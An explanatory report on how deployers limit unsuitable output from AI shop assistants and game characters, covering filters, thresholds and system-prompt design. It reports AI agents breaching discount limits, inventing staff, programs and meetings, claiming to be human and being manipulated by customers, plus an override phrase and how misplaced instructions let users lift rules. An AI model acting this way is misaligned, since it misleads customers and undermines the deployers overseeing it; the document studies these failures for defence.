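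The odds calculation used for Bramble, the toy badger, roughly shows how much a narrow role helps. Each message multiplies the starting odds by a factor r. Suppose Juniper's instructions make the starting odds of a sexual conversation 100 times lower than for a character in a fantasy game. If every message pushes slightly in a sexual direction, with an r of 1.5, that advantage is gone after twelve messages, because 1.5¹² is about 130. One blunt request with an r of 100 would remove it immediately. If a customer talks only about pans, with an r of 1 or less, the advantage remains. The numbers are invented and leave out any training to refuse, but they show why a narrow role is far better at preventing sexual output when customers aren't seeking it than when they are determined to get it.

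The customer's wording can also change the setting a model writes for. Warmerdam (2020), in *GPT-3*, tested the model for Rasa, a chatbot software company. He gave it several requests a customer might make to book a hotel, then had it write similar lines about food. After "I want to order a pizza", it wrote lines that suited an online assistant, such as a request for ham and pineapple. After "Give me a pizza", it wrote lines that suited a customer in a restaurant, such as a request for a table in the smoking area. Warmerdam acknowledges that chance may explain part of the difference, and GPT-3 had little of the instruction-following training that later models received.

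Warmerdam advised businesses not to send GPT-3's text straight to customers. He objected to its false statements and its prejudice about groups including women, Muslims and black people. None of his examples was sexual.

### The phone seller that kept selling

For *Analysis of a GPT-3 chatbot with respect to its input in a sales dialogue*, Premm, Peukert and colleagues (2023) built a sales assistant called Melissa on a version of GPT-3 and asked nine people to buy a smartphone from it. The participants imagined a budget of €500 and believed they could get up to 15% off. The researchers had set Melissa's maximum discount at 5%, hoping the disappointment would provoke some angry messages. They asked one group to write long messages and the other short ones.

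With the short messages, Melissa kept to the 5% discount limit but asked people early and repeatedly whether they wanted to buy. One participant complained that even a request for a recommendation led to another sales question. With the long messages, people could give reasons for a lower price, and Melissa suggested a discount above the limit when someone claimed to be a student or short of money.

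The customers got the discounts by haggling, but they did not ask to be pestered. Premm and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a typical reply length and padded its replies with sales talk when a short question needed only a short answer. A very short message may also have given the model little to respond to except its instructions to sell a phone. They tested neither explanation.

Their extensive pre-tests had not revealed the pestering, which appeared only with the participants. They report no sexual output, but nine conversations of 10 to 20 minutes add up to three hours at most, far too little to reveal a rare failure.

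### Chatbots that swear on request

The parcel company DPD had a more public failure in January 2024, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) covered for Fortune in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*. A musician, Ashley Beauchamp, had been trying unsuccessfully to trace a missing parcel through the company's chatbot. Digital Trends' *AI chatbot goes rogue during customer service exchange* reports that the chatbot then wrote a poem criticising DPD at his request. It also swore when he asked it to.

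In a statement quoted by TechInformed, DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and said it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. By DPD's account, the fault lasted about a day. The company could act quickly because it also had human staff to answer customers. DPD did not explain what the update had changed. A new model, a lost instruction or a filter that no longer ran could each have caused the same fault, and another deployer would need to know which.

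Beauchamp elicited the output, as did the people in Gizmodo's *I’d Buy That for a Dollar*, who found they could trick a Californian car dealership's chatbot into making all kinds of odd statements. Beauchamp's post drew nearly two million views, which is a reason to think that unprompted sexual replies from shop bots are uncommon, because a screenshot of one sent to a customer asking about a parcel would probably attract even more attention. This is weak evidence of the actual rate, since retailers don't publish their logs and many customers would close the window without reporting the reply.

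*SweEval* (Patel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily models swear when told to. The researchers wrote 109 English instructions for everyday writing tasks, each with a requirement to include a swear word. Of these, 75 were formal, such as business emails, sales pitches and customer support, and 34 were informal. In one, the model had to act as an unhappy customer whose kitchen appliance had broken. The researchers paired each instruction with each of 25 highly offensive words, making 2,725 prompts. They gave these to 13 openly available models from Mistral, Microsoft, Alibaba and Meta, with the software set to remove random variation. They checked the replies by hand and counted a failure when the model completed the task and used the word.

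The failure rate averaged 46% and ranged from 19% to 72%. The table compares six of the models on all the English prompts and on the 100 about customer support.

| Model | All English prompts | Customer support |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 2 | 72% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 24% | 13% |

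Larger models were not reliably safer. The larger Llama 3 swore about twice as often as the smaller one, but the smaller Qwen2.5 was worse than the larger one. The customer support figures come from only four instructions, each repeated with 25 words, so a gap like that between the Qwen models could depend on how a model processed one or two sentences.

In tests by Patel and colleagues, the 13 models swore in response to 47% of the formal English prompts and 44% of the informal ones. They conclude that formal settings led to more swearing, but their counts are higher for formal prompts mainly because there were more than twice as many of them. A businesslike task did not make swearing less likely, or much more likely. Even when the task was to teach a baby or a child, the models used the English swear word about 35% of the time.

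They did so more often when the word came from another language. The average rose to 62% with Hindi swear words in the same English instructions, and to about 72% when the Hindi words were spelled in the Latin alphabet. The researchers suggest that these words were too rare in the training data for the models to recognise them as offensive. A shop with Hindi-speaking customers would learn little from a test that used only English swear words.

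These figures measure elicited output, and some of it isn't harmful, although the paper labels it that way. A person who wants help with an angry letter about a broken kettle may reasonably want a swear word in it. The models were also tested without a shop's instruction to stay polite, so the 99% doesn't estimate how often DPD's chatbot would swear. The models date from before 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

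### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

All of these conversations were short, but an experiment called Project Vend involved a much longer one. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context.

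Staff immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. According to Anthropic, it refused orders for sensitive items and would not explain how to produce harmful substances. But customers talked it into numerous discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

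This contrast probably reflects where each limit came from. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with dangerous substances, whoever deploys it. Nobody had trained it to protect a shop's profit margin, so only its instructions told it to hold the price, and its training to be helpful worked against them. A deployer that wants a stricter standard than the provider's, as Copper & Thyme does for suggestive jokes, is in a similar position.

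Claudius's oddest failure began on March 31, 2025, when it referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes an invented meeting at which security explained that, as an April Fool's joke, somebody had modified it to believe it was human. After telling the staff this, it went back to running the shop.

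No customer had asked for any of this, and it developed over most of a day, so it counts as drift. Anthropic does not know what set it off, though it notes that Claudius treated Slack as email. Imitation of its own earlier text would explain the sequence, though this is a guess based on one episode. The invented colleague would have made a meeting in person more plausible, and the meeting would have made a blazer more plausible. The April Fool's story would then have put into the context a reason for the character to talk like a machine again. None of the text was sexual, but for a day the model strayed from the shopkeeper role that its instructions described throughout.

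### A manager, a checklist and some reporters

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and rewrote its instructions. Anthropic also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It added no new filters against manipulation.

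A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, was added as Claudius's manager and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price. Seymour Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved roughly 89% of them. The manager reduced one form of the unwanted behaviour, but the tendency behind it remained. The same happened with AI Dungeon's word list, when the game replaced forbidden words with euphemisms.

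Anthropic says the manager was weak partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. More forceful instructions eventually stopped these exchanges.

Procedures helped more. The new instructions made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waiting times. Better instructions also reduced the unwise discounts. It is hard to judge how much the instructions helped, because the model and the tools changed too, and Anthropic notes that staff had begun to tire of asking for deals.

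Some customers persuaded Claudius to change its manner as well as its prices, for example by ending every message with a particular emoji or sign-off. One told it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the new manager. After a few more messages, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

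Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. They too found ways to get goods for free, so this is another case of elicited output. Their results are a useful check because the reporters had no connection with Anthropic.

### Seven vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Six models had run the machines, which had served more than 500 customers and made over $14,000 in sales. The company's list of misbehaviour to watch for includes sending inappropriate emails, but none of the eight examples it published is sexual.

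The examples are a selection, so they don't rule out sexual replies. However, Andon Labs staff read almost every exchange with customers, and on most days people at each site tried several times to fool the agents, so sexual replies would probably have come to light if they had been at all common. The customers were also colleagues writing on an office messaging system, which may have discouraged them from seeking such replies.

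The closest thing to an unsuitable manner was overfamiliarity. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, called customers "brother" and, at a customer's request, started its messages to them with scores for their trust and business sense. It also launched a "happy hour" to increase sales, offering $50 of store credit for $1. One customer bought $50,000 of credit, then used it to pay the $1,000 bill. The agent also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When questioned about whether the shop could afford all this, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

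Andon Labs reports that reminding an agent of its goal and asking it to consider what was feasible worked well against a stream of such requests. The company gives no figures, but its account is consistent with the idea of repeating the system prompt during a long conversation.

Some agents made things up even when employees asked ordinary questions and were not trying to trick them. An agent running on GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a program that filled a shopping cart on Amazon, and when an employee doubted this, it made up technical details of the program. Another agent, asked who made sure that prices were fair, described a pricing team and then made up names for its four members.

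A manager agent drifted when Andon Labs was slow to process some refunds. Over about half an hour, its reasoning filled with capital letters, skulls and talk of an "apocalypse". Agents usually used the most extreme language with each other and wrote more soberly to customers. If a shop accidentally displayed these internal messages, customers would see language that a test of its customer chat had missed.

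The report and Anthropic's account are not fully independent, because some of the examples come from a shop called Vendings and Stuff, which is the name Claudius chose for its business.

### Remarks that no model wrote

Early in 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained that its assistant, Olive, made strange personal remarks. Pulse's *Australian supermarket giant pulls back AI assistant after human-like replies* reports that Olive mentioned its mother and made typing noises during routine exchanges, such as one about a date of birth. Woolworths had just announced an upgrade to Google's Gemini, according to CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*, but the company traced the remarks to scripts that an employee had written years earlier to make Olive seem more human, and removed them.

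The customers had not prompted the remarks, and changing the model or filtering its output might not have fixed a line stored elsewhere in the software. University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) adds a commercial argument against such scripts. A friendly personality raises customers' expectations, so they tend to be more dissatisfied when the bot fails than when a plainly mechanical one does.

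The table sorts the cases by the distinction between unprompted output, elicited output and drift, applied here to unsuitable behaviour of any kind.

| Character | What it did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gap's assistant | Answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany | Elicited |
| Amazon's review tool | Recommended racist books, wrote a false job application | Elicited |
| Melissa | Kept asking customers to buy | Unprompted |
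| Melissa | Exceeded its discount limit | Elicited |
| DPD's chatbot | Swore and criticised the company | Elicited |
| Car dealership's chatbot | Made odd statements | Elicited |
| Claudius | Gave away goods and discounts, including to reporters | Elicited |
| Claudius | Claimed to be a man in a blazer | Drift |
| Claudius and Seymour Cash | Discussed transcendence all night | Drift |
| Andon Labs' agents | Sold goods and credit at absurd prices | Elicited |
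| Andon Labs' agents | Invented a program and a pricing team | Unprompted |
| Andon Labs' manager agent | Wrote of an apocalypse over late refunds | Drift |
| Olive | Talked about its mother | Unprompted, from a script |

Users elicited most of these cases, but that may not be true of shop bots' failures in general. People who trick a chatbot usually want to show somebody the result, while a customer who gets a pushy sales question or a made-up delivery date may not recognise it as a fault. Drift appears only in the agents that ran for weeks or months. A parcel company's chatbot starts afresh with each customer, so it has much less opportunity to drift.

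### Approving a purchase and approving a sentence

The most dependable control in these shops was a person who approved purchases. At one site, people made Slack profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's and convinced the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human had to complete the final step. Claudius had no access to a payment system either, so it could not carry out the deals it agreed to.

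The harm from sexual text is done as soon as the customer reads it, so it has to be caught before it is sent. A human reviewer stopped one unsuitable email, in which an agent offered to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on behalf of its vending business. That email could wait for approval, but a customer in a live chat expects an answer within seconds. If Juniper wrote 10,000 replies a day and a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, checking them all would take about 28 hours of work a day.

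Andon Labs uses other models to monitor its agents' messages in real time. To save money, it gives these models only a short stretch of conversation at a time, with some overlap between stretches. A reasoning model later checks much longer sections for problems that develop slowly. This system reports bad messages to staff but does not block them, so the customer may already have read them by the time staff are alerted. A shop that needs to prevent such messages has to check each reply automatically before sending it or limit the replies the assistant can give.

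## How filters decide and what they get wrong

A person cannot approve every reply in a live chat, so a deployer must leave most decisions to a filter, which checks customers' messages, the character's replies or both. Some filters match words against a list. Others are classifiers, trained on labelled examples, that return a score, and some are language models prompted with the deployer's written rules.

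### Word lists

A word list filter checks whether a message contains any of the listed words. It costs almost nothing to run, and the deployer can always see why it blocked something, but it doesn't take the rest of the sentence into account. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines a list of sexual vocabulary used to remove any text containing one of its words, and cites earlier research showing that such lists also remove sex education, harmless mentions of body parts and non-pornographic writing by queer people. That research concerned lists for cleaning training text, but a chemist's assistant would struggle to answer ordinary questions if the same list were applied to its replies.

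Stories cause many of these false alarms. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list to check messages people sent to chatbots and flagged 0.45% of them for sexual terms. Without a safeguard for long messages, the figure rose to 0.57%. The extra flags were less reliable than the others and came from long messages, which included pasted books, fiction and code. Storytelling games consist largely of such text.

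Word lists also miss a lot of sexual content, such as the euphemisms in AI Dungeon's safe mode. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat between human players, found that sexual content often took the form of partial words, broken spellings or innuendo. AI characters seldom misspell anything, so odd spelling is mainly a problem for lists that check customers' messages, while euphemism is a problem in both customers' messages and characters' replies.

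### Scores and thresholds

A classifier takes a message, sometimes with the one before it, and returns a score for each category, such as 0.83 for sexual content and 0.02 for violence. A score of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of such messages would break the deployer's rules, because the people who labelled the training examples followed different rules.

The deployer chooses a threshold, and the filter flags every message whose score reaches it. Suppose a storytelling game produces 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 break its rules. At a threshold of 0.5, its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore catches 950, misses 50 and flags 9,990 acceptable replies. Only about 9% of its 10,940 flags are right.

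The filter is wrong about only 1% of acceptable replies, but there are 999 of those for every bad one. The table adds two other thresholds, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Bad replies caught | Bad replies missed | Acceptable replies flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 500 | 58% |

A toymaker might accept the first row, since a child loses little when a toy bear changes the subject. The publisher of a game for adults might prefer the last row. A better classifier would improve every row, but moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

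### What the errors cost

A reviewer would need about 30 hours to check the 10,940 flags at ten seconds each. Ten seconds is enough to check a shop assistant's remark, but a reviewer of fiction has to read back through the story. At a minute each, the same flags would take 182 hours. More than 90% of the flags would be false alarms, and reviewers who see little else may start approving flags without reading them properly.

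A reviewer who read only the flagged replies would never see the 50 misses. They are among the 989,060 replies the filter passed, so someone reading those at random would find about one miss in every 20,000.

If a session has 50 replies and every reply carries the same risk, about 5% of sessions would contain a bad reply without the filter. With the filter, 0.25% would, but about 40% of sessions would lose at least one acceptable reply. If the false alarms came in clusters, for example all during one siege, fewer players would be affected, but those players might lose the whole battle.

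The interruption is worse when a service displays each reply as the model writes it. A filter that checks the text as it appears can stop a reply mid-sentence, but checking the full reply first makes the customer wait. Kieserman and colleagues found Reddit posts in which Character.AI users complained that filtering interrupted scenes just as they were building to a climax. Users also called the filtering inconsistent, because characters could still make degrading remarks about people's gender or disabilities.

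### Error rates of real filters

The assumed 1% false-alarm rate may be too low. *PGuard* (2026), written by the developers of the filter of the same name, reports that versions of the filter blocked between 2.3% and 2.8% of harmless replies in ordinary text traffic. At those rates, with the same 95% catch rate, only 3 or 4 flags in 100 would be correct.

A filter's false-alarm rate also depends on what people send it. The PGuard versions stopped about 4% to 5% of harmless text messages from users, but at most 0.6% when the traffic included other media such as images. On two sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, one version stopped about 6% and the others 14% to 15%. Stories full of fights and love affairs are probably closer to those questions than to ordinary traffic, so a supplier's general false-alarm figure is likely too low for a game.

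*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten filters on 68 published conversations in which an AI system had embarrassed or harmed the business using it. The researchers, from the AI testing company Giskard, also rewrote the AI's side of each conversation to remove the fault, then counted how many corrected versions each filter flagged. For comparison, they gave three general language models the same task, along with the researchers' own list of hazards. The table shows six of the filters and two of the models.

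| Filter | Real failures caught, of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |

More than a third of the failures were false or invented statements, which most content filters do not look for, so these figures are not error rates for sexual text, and OpenAI's 8 out of 68 is weak evidence of how well its filter recognises a sex scene. The method also made filters that read one message at a time look better than they were. The researchers counted a failure as caught if such a filter flagged something the user had written, but they checked only the AI's messages in the corrected versions.

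The general models did best, and 61 of GPT-4o's 66 flags were right. But half of the conversations in this test were bad. In the invented game, where one reply in a thousand is bad, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 897 correct flags and about 73,500 false ones, so only about 1 flag in 80 would be right. This probably overstates the number of false flags, because the corrected conversations still contained the user's provocative messages and would be harder to classify than ordinary play. A deployer should still ask how common bad text was in a supplier's test before relying on a figure like 92% correct.

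### Filters that read the deployer's rules

A language model can act as a filter if it is given the deployer's written rules, the conversation, and a request to report any violations. Such filters differ in what they return. DynaGuard gives a pass or a fail, while FlexGuard gives a category and a risk score from 0 to 100. ShieldLM labels a reply safe, unsafe or controversial and explains why. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard can list every rule that a conversation breaks. With any of them, a deployer can change the policy by editing the written rules, without training a new classifier.

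*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works using 1,000 conversations of about 13 turns each, with three policies for every conversation. Sexual content is one of its ten subjects. The cases include an intimate scene that is meant to be sensual but not pornographic, and an avatar platform that allows erotic role-play only in private rooms for verified adults.

The simplest policies have about 16 rules, each of which a model can judge separately. The second set adds exceptions, which cancel a rule in certain circumstances, and conditions, which make a rule stricter. The third set's rules use the vocabulary of an invented regulatory system, so that a model can't fall back on its training. A conversation breaks about six rules on average. The table shows how often each model identified exactly the rules that were broken.

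| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

An exact match is a stricter standard than most deployers need. A game can correctly block a reply after finding only one of the six broken rules. If the score allows one missed rule and one wrongly added rule in a typical case, GPT-5.5's results rise to 85%, 75% and 45%. Neither measure shows how often a model would block an acceptable reply. The results are also averages over all ten subjects, and most of the conversations are requests for advice or help with drafting, not stories.

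GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged a chatbot's reply under a rule against suggesting that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. The chatbot had said that some people might argue this, but explained that most academic guidelines rule it out. GPT-5.5 also wrongly flagged the advice to delete biometric data "after the event, perhaps" under a rule against giving exact deadlines for deleting it. For each of these two types of rule, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the errors they sampled came from matching words without checking who was making the claim, or from ignoring a qualifier such as "exact".

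Similar mistakes would be a nuisance in fiction. If a romance game prohibits explicit descriptions of sex, a filter that ignores the word "explicit" may block a kiss. If a fantasy game prohibits scenes of assault, the filter may block dialogue in which a character reports an assault to the town guard.

A model's own safety habits can also override the written rule. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models several criteria. One allowed text in which sensitive expressions were absent, mild or incidental, but some models still flagged inoffensive text. Under another, models blocked requests that mentioned harmful procedures, although the criterion did not call for this. The paper acknowledges that many businesses would want such requests blocked. A deployer whose rules are looser than the model's habits, such as the publisher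 of a horror game, is likely to meet this problem more often than a toymaker.

*SafePyramid* suggests that rules without exceptions are easier for filters to apply. Giving GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B one rule at a time, with the relevant context already sorted, raised its score on the second set of policies from 2% to 42%, but 16 rules would then need 16 runs for each reply. The researchers' checklist for that set excluded subjective words such as "inappropriate" and "reasonable", because two people could apply them differently. Juniper's instruction to keep replies "suitable for all ages" is subjective in the same way, and "no remarks about a customer's body" would work better as a filter rule.

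A deployer also has to plan for a filter that returns no verdict. GPT-5.5 refused to assess 7.9% of the cases and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the scores exclude these refusals. Blocking every unassessed reply would greatly increase false alarms, while sending them all would let any inappropriate ones through.

A model that reads a policy is slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier, so a deployer might use both. In the invented game, a classifier with a threshold of 0.2 would send 50,940 of the million replies to the slower model. If that model confirmed 95% of the correct flags and dismissed 90% of the false ones, together they would catch about 940 bad replies and block about 5,000 acceptable ones. That is almost as many bad replies as the single filter caught, with half the false alarms.

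The calculation assumes that the second filter usually recognises the first one's mistakes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* gives some reason to doubt this. Two of the three trained filters it tested agreed moderately with the list of sexual words, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those two filters agreed with each other more closely, at 0.6. Some of this agreement must be on correct decisions, but filters that react to the same words will also tend to block the same harmless scenes.

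### Why fiction is hard

Suppose a character says, "Don't stop now, we're nearly there." The line is fine if two characters are climbing a mountain, but a children's game would have to block it if they are in bed. A filter given only this line returns the same score in both cases, so no threshold can separate them. None of the ten filters that Le Jeune and colleagues tested could take in a whole conversation. At most, they processed the latest turn.

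A filter can reread the whole story before each reply, but this is expensive. If each exchange between player and character is 200 words long, a 50-exchange session contains 10,000 words, and the filter has to process 255,000 in total, about 25 times as many. Deployers can save money by having the filter read only the most recent part, as Andon Labs does in monitoring its shop agents, but the filter may then miss earlier text that makes a line unsuitable.

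A filter can miss a character's age when the story only implies it. A character might mention a spelling test and a lost milk tooth in the third exchange, then appear in a romantic scene in the fortieth. Neither exchange contains a number, so a pattern like the one that flagged an "8-year-old laptop" in AI Dungeon would find nothing. A filter that reads only the last ten exchanges would process the romantic scene without the earlier clues to the character's age. The deployer could have another program record each character's age as the story progresses and give that record to the filter, though a mistake in the record would then affect every later decision.

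Fiction causes filters both to flag harmless text and to miss harmful requests. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another filter, found that most genuine false alarms came from alarming words in harmless contexts, while the main weakness in detecting harm was requests presented as role-play or elaborate stories. Making a filter more lenient towards stories would reduce the false alarms but would probably let through more of those requests.

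The paper adds that the test's own label was open to dispute in a meaningful share of the apparent errors. Such disputes are common with love scenes. A line that suits one deployer may not suit another, and two editors at the same game company might disagree. If nobody has settled what the rule means, the filter's error rate depends partly on who labels the test.

A story's genre or reputation may also influence a filter based on a language model. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) asked models about books that people had tried to restrict. The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their answers, although the researchers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the books contained any. The models were describing books rather than deciding whether to block text, but a filter with the same tendency might wrongly flag a vampire romance.

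### When the provider's filter stops a fight

A deployer can set its own filter to suit its stories, but it may have no control over the provider's. Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025), in *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*, ran into this problem at Aalborg University in Denmark with ChatRPG, a text game in the style of Dungeons & Dragons. An OpenAI model acted as the game master, telling the story and deciding what happened, as a person does in a tabletop game. Twelve people played two versions of the game, and their tasks included defeating an enemy in a fight.

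According to the researchers, OpenAI's content filters "significantly impacted" some players' experience, especially in combat. The filters restricted what players could do and what the game could reply, which interrupted play and made players feel less in control. Combat is a normal part of this genre, and the researchers had told all the players to fight. Rewording an attack might have got a player past the filter, but it would have spoiled the scene.

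The study gives no count of blocked turns, so it can't show how often this happened. Its discussion also doesn't distinguish between a separate filter and a refusal by the model itself, which can look much the same to a player but need different fixes. The blocked scenes were violent, not sexual, and OpenAI was about to relax its policies. The case still illustrates well how a provider's general standard can override a game's own.

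Jørgensen and colleagues suggest running a model on the developer's own computers, with safeguards designed for the game's themes and audience. This would remove the mismatch, but the developer would have to build and test all the safeguards itself. That can go badly, as it did when AI Dungeon ran without OpenAI's filters.

### Testing a filter on the stories it will read

None of the figures above measures how often filters err on sexual content in fiction that develops over many turns. A deployer can get a closer estimate by testing a filter on its own material. The test would need acceptable scenes, including battles, childbirth, medical treatment and kissing, and scenes that break the deployer's rules, all with the earlier conversation attached. At least two people should label the scenes separately, because any disagreement would point to a rule that needs rewriting.

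If one scene in a thousand is bad, the company would have to read 200,000 replies from ordinary play to collect 200 bad ones, so it would be better to have writers produce them. If the filter then caught 190 of the 200, a 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 91% to 98%. If it also flagged 20 of 2,000 acceptable scenes, the interval for its false-alarm rate would be roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. At those rates, the filter would block about 6,000 to 15,000 acceptable replies in the million-reply game.

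## Limiting what the character can say before it speaks

Limiting what a character can say reduces the number of unsuitable replies a filter has to catch, in some cases to zero. From the weakest limit to the strictest, a deployer can use instructions in the system prompt, training that makes the model decline or change the subject, a list of approved replies for the model to choose from, or a fixed script. Each stricter limit makes the character less able to handle unexpected questions.

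Suppose a customer of Copper & Thyme gets some friendly advice about frying pans, then types "Can I take you home tonight, Juniper?" The table gives an invented reply under each limit.

| Limit | Juniper's reply | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Only if there's room beside the casserole dish!" | The model |
| Training | "I'm just the shop's assistant, but I can help you choose a pan." | The model |
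| Approved replies | "Yes, if you order before five and collect from the shop." | Staff |
| Fixed script | "Please choose products, deliveries or returns." | Staff |

### Instructions in the system prompt

The joke about the casserole dish arguably follows Juniper's instructions, which ask for replies that are cheeky and suitable for all ages. But the customer may answer with something bolder, and the joke is now part of the context for the model's next reply. The shop could delete "a little cheeky" from the instructions, much as Ubisoft had to reprogram its flirtatious character. It could also add an instruction such as "If a customer makes a romantic remark, reply in one polite sentence and ask what they want to cook." This is probably more useful than a ban on "inappropriate" replies because it tells the model how to respond.

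Instructions restrict Juniper little, since it can still discuss cast iron at any length, but they don't guarantee that it will follow them. Suppose the new wording cuts the chance of a flirtatious answer to such remarks from 20% to 0.5%. If 400 customers a month make one, the shop goes from 80 flirtatious answers a month to two. In Project Vend, better instructions likewise reduced the unwise discounts without ending them.

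The deployer's instructions outrank anything the customer types, but only if they are in the deployer's own message. If the shop's software puts them inside the customer's message, they have only the customer's rank. Under the *Model Spec*, a later message overrides an earlier one of equal rank, so a customer who then types "ignore the rule about romantic remarks" can override that rule.

A role description can also remove a limit that the deployer never thought about. OpenAI wants its models to avoid swearing, but this is only a "guideline", a default that context can override. A request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override it, so a game company that writes a shopkeeper that way may have permitted swearing by accident. If children play the game, the company should explicitly prohibit swearing.

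### What OpenAI and Anthropic let a deployer change

OpenAI gives each rule in the *Model Spec* a rank. Nobody can override a "root" rule, and only OpenAI can change a "system" rule. Deployers can change the defaults below those, and users can change some of them. The October 2025 version put the rule against erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, and extreme gore at the system rank. Neither Copper & Thyme nor the publisher of a romance game for adults could therefore lift it by editing a system prompt, although either could set a stricter rule.

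The rule's exception for artistic and other suitable contexts leaves some room for judgment, so a publisher can't know exactly what the model will refuse. Sexual content about minors is a clearer case. In one example, a user asks for a story about a pupil and a teacher, and the approved reply is a refusal with an offer to write about the consequences instead, without sexual detail.

An archived version of Anthropic's policy for users of its models bars customers from generating pornography or "content meant for sexual gratification". Anthropic reorganised the policy in June 2024, partly to emphasise that certain rules apply to every user. Its ban on sexualising minors covers fiction and role-play, according to the text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Children's Safety Protections*. Deployers have no general power to waive these rules. Anthropic also makes them responsible for the safeguards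 on their products and requires additional ones if minors talk to the model directly.

A usage policy and a description of model behaviour have different effects. A deployer that breaks the policy can lose its account, but the policy doesn't make any reply less probable. The provider can only do that by training the model.

### Training a model to decline or redirect

A provider can train a model on examples of unwelcome requests paired with good answers, and a deployer can add its own examples. Copper & Thyme might write 500 flirtatious remarks, each followed by a reply that politely returns to cookware. After fine-tuning on these, the model is likely to answer flirtation that way even if the software drops the system prompt during a long conversation.

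The main drawback is that the model may refuse harmless questions. If all the training examples involve bodies and flirting, Juniper could refuse questions about chicken breasts. The shop would need to add examples of innocent questions that use similar words, with normal answers.

Training still leaves no guarantee. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why its models depart from its written rules:

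- The company may have updated the rules since it trained the model.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules.
- Real use includes more situations than any training can cover.
- A model can give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

If most of the 500 remarks contained the word "date", Juniper's model might learn to redirect only messages with that word and still flirt with a customer who asked to take Juniper home.

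OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow the *Model Spec* and found 72% compliance for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures come from a small number of examples for each rule and cover everything from honesty to tone, so they don't measure how often ordinary replies break a rule, or how often they break one about sex. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence that models follow such rules, and leaves open whether deployers should also publish rules and evidence.

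### Four models asked to play a girlfriend

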